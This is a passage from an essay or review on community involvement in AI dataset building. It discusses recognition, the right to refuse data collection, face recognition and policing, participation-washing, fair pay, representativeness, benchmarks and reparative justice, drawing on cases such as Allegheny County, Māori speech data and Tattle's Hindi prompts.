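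Community involvement often fails to give people a say. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county said community engagement had been a priority and listed six meetings about the project. But the outside participants named in its evaluation were mainly professionals, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Researchers had recorded affected families' concerns, but no official document shows that the county considered or rejected them.

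An outsider can't check whether people had a say without a record of what they asked for and what changed as a result. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes keeping this record in a ledger, because current governance frameworks rarely bind developers to act on what communities tell them. The most informative entries would be requests that require the developer to spend money or accept lower accuracy, since a developer can accept easy suggestions without giving up any control.

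Birhane and colleagues add that a company's workshops cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force. Volunteers could improve a face dataset, but they would have no authority to let the police use it on everyone else.

### Who may settle the categories

In political philosophy, recognition means treating people as having equal standing in society. An argument for involvement based on recognition runs as follows:

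1. To build a dataset about people, somebody has to decide which groups to include, what to call them and how to picture them.
2. People disagree about these questions, and no measurement can settle them.
3. The answers affect how others treat the group.
4. People with standing in the group should therefore settle these questions, or at least be able to reopen them.

Even groups with much in common can disagree about a name, as when one organisation chose "people of short stature" and another chose "people with dwarfism".

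*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) supports involving communities but argues that more accurate representation cannot by itself deliver just recognition. It uses the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", under which all adults can deal with one another as peers. This requires enough material resources and a culture that does not systematically devalue some kinds of people. Fraser illustrates why money alone is not enough with the example of a Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop.

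Engelmann and Susser give three reasons why accuracy is not enough. First, accurately depicting an unjust society can help keep it unjust. Image searches once returned mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse", which roughly matched the American workforce but may have reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-paid job. Second, somebody has to decide what counts as accurate, and the institution running a project usually chooses whom to ask and whether to act on the answers. Third, groups have no fixed membership or culture for a picture to match. If half of a group's members rate a picture 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, a model trained on the average will learn a rating of 3, which no member gave.

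Fraser's standard also limits what a community may decide. If a religious minority wanted recognition for practices that lower women's standing, its request would not meet it. Engelmann and Susser conclude that people have to settle such questions through public debate, and that no metric can settle them.

The case against relying on accuracy alone is convincing, but it gives dataset builders little practical help. Builders have to release some set of categories, and the public may never agree on one. Rough categories are also good enough for some purposes. For example, a tester needs pictures of people in wheelchairs, but not an agreed definition of disability, to find out whether a car's cameras miss them. Builders can at least keep each annotator's rating instead of only the average, and publish a way to challenge the labels.

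Researchers could test part of the argument by showing employers different sets of pictures of disabled people and measuring whether the pictures change whom they invite to interview. If more accurate pictures made no difference, that would strengthen Engelmann and Susser's doubts about accuracy, but it would also strengthen doubts about how much pictures affect a group's standing.

### Saying no before collection

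Involvement can also stop a dataset from being made:

1. Some datasets would harm the people in them, however carefully somebody built them.
2. Builders can rarely undo the harm after release.
3. The people at risk are often better placed than the builders to see it coming.
4. They should therefore be able to refuse before anyone collects the data.

Some datasets stayed in use after they were withdrawn, which strongly supports the claim that harm is hard to undo. The claim that communities foresee harm better than builders do is harder to show, because a dataset that a community successfully refuses is never built and so can't be studied.

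The best-known refusal to share data concerns speech. Birhane and colleagues recount that in 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in 10 days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community refused to give the data to outside companies, arguing that people with no connection to the language would end up shaping its future and that any technology made from the recordings should benefit Māori first.

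Other writers defend refusal more generally. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) argues that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights seems to entitle Indigenous peoples to a role in any collection of language data that affects them, and that developers should respect those who do not want to share. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) describes the Feminist Data Manifest-No, a list of 32 refusals, one of which rejects data practices that make people easier to track. Its supporters also commit to working with minority groups by consent.

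A right to refuse is useful only if people can exercise it early enough. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in city projects has to begin when an authority commissions or buys a system. The disability organisations would have had to refuse publication before signing their contracts.

Refusal also works best for people who hold the data. The Māori community had made its own recordings, but a group whose photographs are already on Flickr cannot stop a company from copying them by refusing to take part. If it refuses, the company might use scraped pictures with worse labels. Researchers could find out how often this happens by following projects after a community has turned them down.

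A collective refusal can also harm members who want the technology, such as a blind person who needs a better object recogniser but whose organisation refuses to supply videos. This is a reason to let individuals contribute to other projects, although their pictures may reveal information about other members.

### Face recognition and surveillance

The case for refusal is strongest where better representation would help somebody watch the people represented. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017), a Black programmer who wants to abolish the police and prisons, argues that Black people should not seek inclusion in the technology. Hassein reasons that police and governments control the uses of face recognition that matter most, that they will use better software to watch Black people more effectively, and that Black people have no reason to help them.

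Hassein sympathises with Joy Buolamwini, who wore a white mask to get face software to detect her face, and accepts that the technology has many uses. But Hassein gives more weight to police use, citing a finding that half of American adults were in police face recognition databases. Baltimore's police used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death.

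Samudzi (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi rejects the reply that better software would mean fewer wrongful arrests, because police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description" and because the American prison system, in Samudzi's view, exists less to catch the right people than to maintain a pool of labour.

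Still, errors also harm the people whom Hassein and Samudzi want to protect. Buolamwini (2019) told Congress about these errors as a researcher and as someone who had experienced "erasure and bias" from machines that analyse faces. Most of the documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States have been of Black people.

Poor accuracy does not reliably hide people. Software that fails to detect a face may let that person go unnoticed, but if it confuses two faces, it can lead the police to the wrong person. Leaving a group out of the training data can make such confusion more common. This weakens Hassein's hope that staying hard to recognise would bring some temporary advantage, but not Hassein's other proposal, a ban on police use, which would prevent both kinds of error and the surveillance too.

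People may still disagree about whether a more accurate system is better. Suppose that in a year of police searches, a new system wrongly flags 10 people instead of 50 and correctly identifies 900 instead of 700. Someone who thinks the police are mostly looking for violent criminals will see both changes as improvements, but someone who thinks they are mostly looking for protesters or undocumented immigrants may decide that the harm from 200 more correct identifications outweighs the benefit of 40 fewer mistakes.

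Records of what the police searched for and what happened next would help settle this. They would also show whether better software leads to more searches. If the software makes a fifth as many errors per search but the police search ten times as often, false matches double.

Denton and colleagues warn that collecting more data from people who are already heavily watched can be "predatory inclusion", which offers people entry to a system on terms that harm them. Williams, in *Fitting the description*, argues that researchers and policymakers should first ask whether some systems, including face recognition, should exist at all. It is fairly easy to answer yes for a pedestrian detector, and better representation is then worth having. But this is difficult for builders because the same photographs could train both a pedestrian detector and the kind of system Williams questions.

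### Unpaid work and shows of approval

Critics worry that involvement can leave a community worse off. Its members spend time and effort, the dataset's builders get the benefits, and the community may get neither pay nor influence. The builders can also advertise the involvement as a sign of the community's approval. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing".

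Sloane and colleagues point out that AI already depends on work that few people would recognise as participation. Photographers, web designers and crowd workers all contributed to ImageNet, and so to every product built on it. People also do a little unpaid labelling when they sort photographs to prove to a website that they are human.

People in power sought the appearance of public approval before computers existed. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled through African chiefs and presented this as local participation in government. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "they profit".

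Neither Sloane and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues conclude that builders should stop involving people. Sloane and colleagues object to involvement without reward or influence, and they recommend asking for consent, offering pay and a way to opt out, fitting each consultation to its setting, and claiming to work for justice only in genuine long-term partnerships.

Fair pay is possible but makes projects more expensive. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle paid 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for data work, to contributors who helped create a set of Hindi prompts for testing language models. It later shared out money left in the budget. Still, one past contributor declined to join because the pay was too low, while another, who had a university post, saw it as a gift. The project won funding only as a pilot, and Tattle learned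 that funders would probably find its approach too expensive for larger datasets.

Community involvement can also distress the people who take part. Tattle's contributors had to discuss hate speech and sexual violence, so Tattle limited sessions to 90 minutes a week and offered counselling for the work on prompts. People who label violent or degrading pictures would need similar protection.

Whether a project exploited its participants is largely an empirical question. Some time after the project ends, researchers could ask participants what they gained, what they lost and whether they would do it again. They should also ask people who dropped out, because those who stay to the end are likely to be the most satisfied.

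### Who speaks for a community

Dataset builders can work closely with only a few people, who may not share the views of the rest of the community. Birhane and colleagues note that the people left out are typically the worst off, such as those who cannot read well, have no spare time or lack social connections. Kim and colleagues cite interviews in which 70% of AI practitioners said the group of people they had involved was not inclusive enough.

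Tattle's contributors disagreed about what to do with their work. Most of those interviewed thought Tattle should decide how to deal with social media companies. As far as they had a view, they leaned towards giving the companies free access if that would reduce abuse. One contributor, who had previously worked on a Tattle dataset as a researcher, wanted more control over the licence. That contributor would probably have lost a majority vote, although an outside critic of technology companies might have thought the minority view more typical of "the community".

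Some contributors, journalists who had faced physical violence, told Tattle that online abuse was not a very big concern for them, and one asked why anyone was trying to solve it. A builder who consults a community only about labels will not find out whether its members consider the problem urgent.

Consulting a community spokesperson should be compared with letting dataset builders decide alone. Even an unrepresentative spokesperson may know more than a researcher in another country, and community members can complain to someone they know. But a builder who has consulted one person might claim that the community agreed, which a builder who decided alone could not do.

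More formal arrangements can help. Choksi and colleagues describe data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together how others may use it, and data trusts, in which a trustee must act in the members' interests. Trusts have legal limits. For example, European law gives people a right to have their data erased, but they cannot currently transfer that right to a trustee. Choksi and colleagues also found that the disability organisations relied heavily on trust and shared memory, which a formal vote might not capture.

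A dataset builder can test how representative a spokesperson is by asking a random sample of community members the same questions. If there is no membership list, the builder could ask several organisations separately. Wide disagreement would be a reason to publish more than one set of labels.

### Scale and common standards

Large models learn from billions of pictures, far more than communities could curate by hand. At 400 photographs each, it would take 2.5 million organisations like the three in the disability project to supply a billion pictures. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) accept a version of this objection, arguing that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every use. They suggest involving communities in particular applications instead, and present case studies from medicine, finance and journalism.

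Consulting local advisers makes sense when developers can still change the application, but it helps less when the fault lies in the underlying model. If a filter has removed most pictures of a group's homes from the training data, a local adviser may notice the resulting errors but be unable to correct them.

The objection also assumes that people have to inspect every picture. Communities could instead help to set rules for the whole dataset, such as which labels to delete, which languages to keep and how strict a quality filter should be. They could also make the test sets, which need far fewer images. In the African translation project that Birhane and colleagues describe, more than 400 people from over 20 countries produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. However, companies with more data and computing power may profit most from such work, so a larger project does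 not necessarily benefit its contributors more.

Community involvement can also make benchmark results harder to compare, because researchers can compare models only if they use the same test and scoring rule. Tattle made its prompts for a benchmark with 12 shared hazard categories, and contributors wanted to change "sex-related crimes" to "sexual violence". If the Hindi test covered one and the English test the other, a score of 90% in Hindi and 85% in English would not show that a model was safer in Hindi.

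However, common standards are not neutral. Denton and colleagues compare benchmarks to infrastructure, which people stop noticing once it works for them. Someone chose to include 120 dog breeds in ImageNet, for example, though few researchers now think about that choice. Denton and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest such choices, because people gain little from seeing how a dataset works if they cannot change it.

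A benchmark can be both stable and open to challenge if its makers keep each version unchanged, release revisions on a schedule, and report results from community-made tests alongside the shared score. Researchers could also test how much the choice of categories matters by ranking the same models under the shared categories and under each community's own. If the rankings are similar, that would suggest that little is lost by comparing models on the shared categories; otherwise, the choice affects which model ranks highest.

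### Whether data work can repair past harm

Some supporters hope that community involvement can make up for past neglect as well as improve future datasets. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues examined this idea at Tattle, where the lead author spent about eight months in 2024 observing the work, helping with it and taking part in 12 interviews. This gave the study unusual access but also made the lead author part of the work it describes.

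Chandhiramowuli and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Walker's account of reparative justice, which requires those responsible for a wrong to acknowledge it, and to accept that the people they harmed deserve repair and that they themselves owe it. They argue that a better dataset may reduce future harm but does not meet this standard, because the people harmed still have no power to hold the companies accountable. They leave open whether data work could become reparative if contributors gained that power.

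The argument depends on Walker's definition. One contributor thought it unfair that platforms would get the slur list free, but saw no conflict in sharing it if it helped women, queer people and trans people even marginally. Someone who cares mainly about reducing abuse could reasonably prefer sharing the list to waiting for companies to admit fault. But reducing abuse is not the same as making amends, and a company should not present it that way.

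Tattle also did not cause the neglect it was responding to, so it could not make amends on the platforms' behalf. It could treat its own contributors better than the industry usually does, through pay, recognition and a say in what happened to the data. Even this was hard, because contributors changed between projects and many did not want to govern a dataset.

If a dataset builder labeled someone's photograph with an insult, adding respectful pictures of other people would improve the dataset but would not repair the harm to that person. An apology, payment or deletion would come closer, although builders of scraped datasets often cannot find the people they would owe.

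Researchers can answer only part of the question with evidence. They could measure whether abuse falls after a platform adopts the slur list, ask the people harmed whether they consider the harm repaired, and record whether the platform makes changes when those people demand them. The last of these is closest to what Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mean by accountability.
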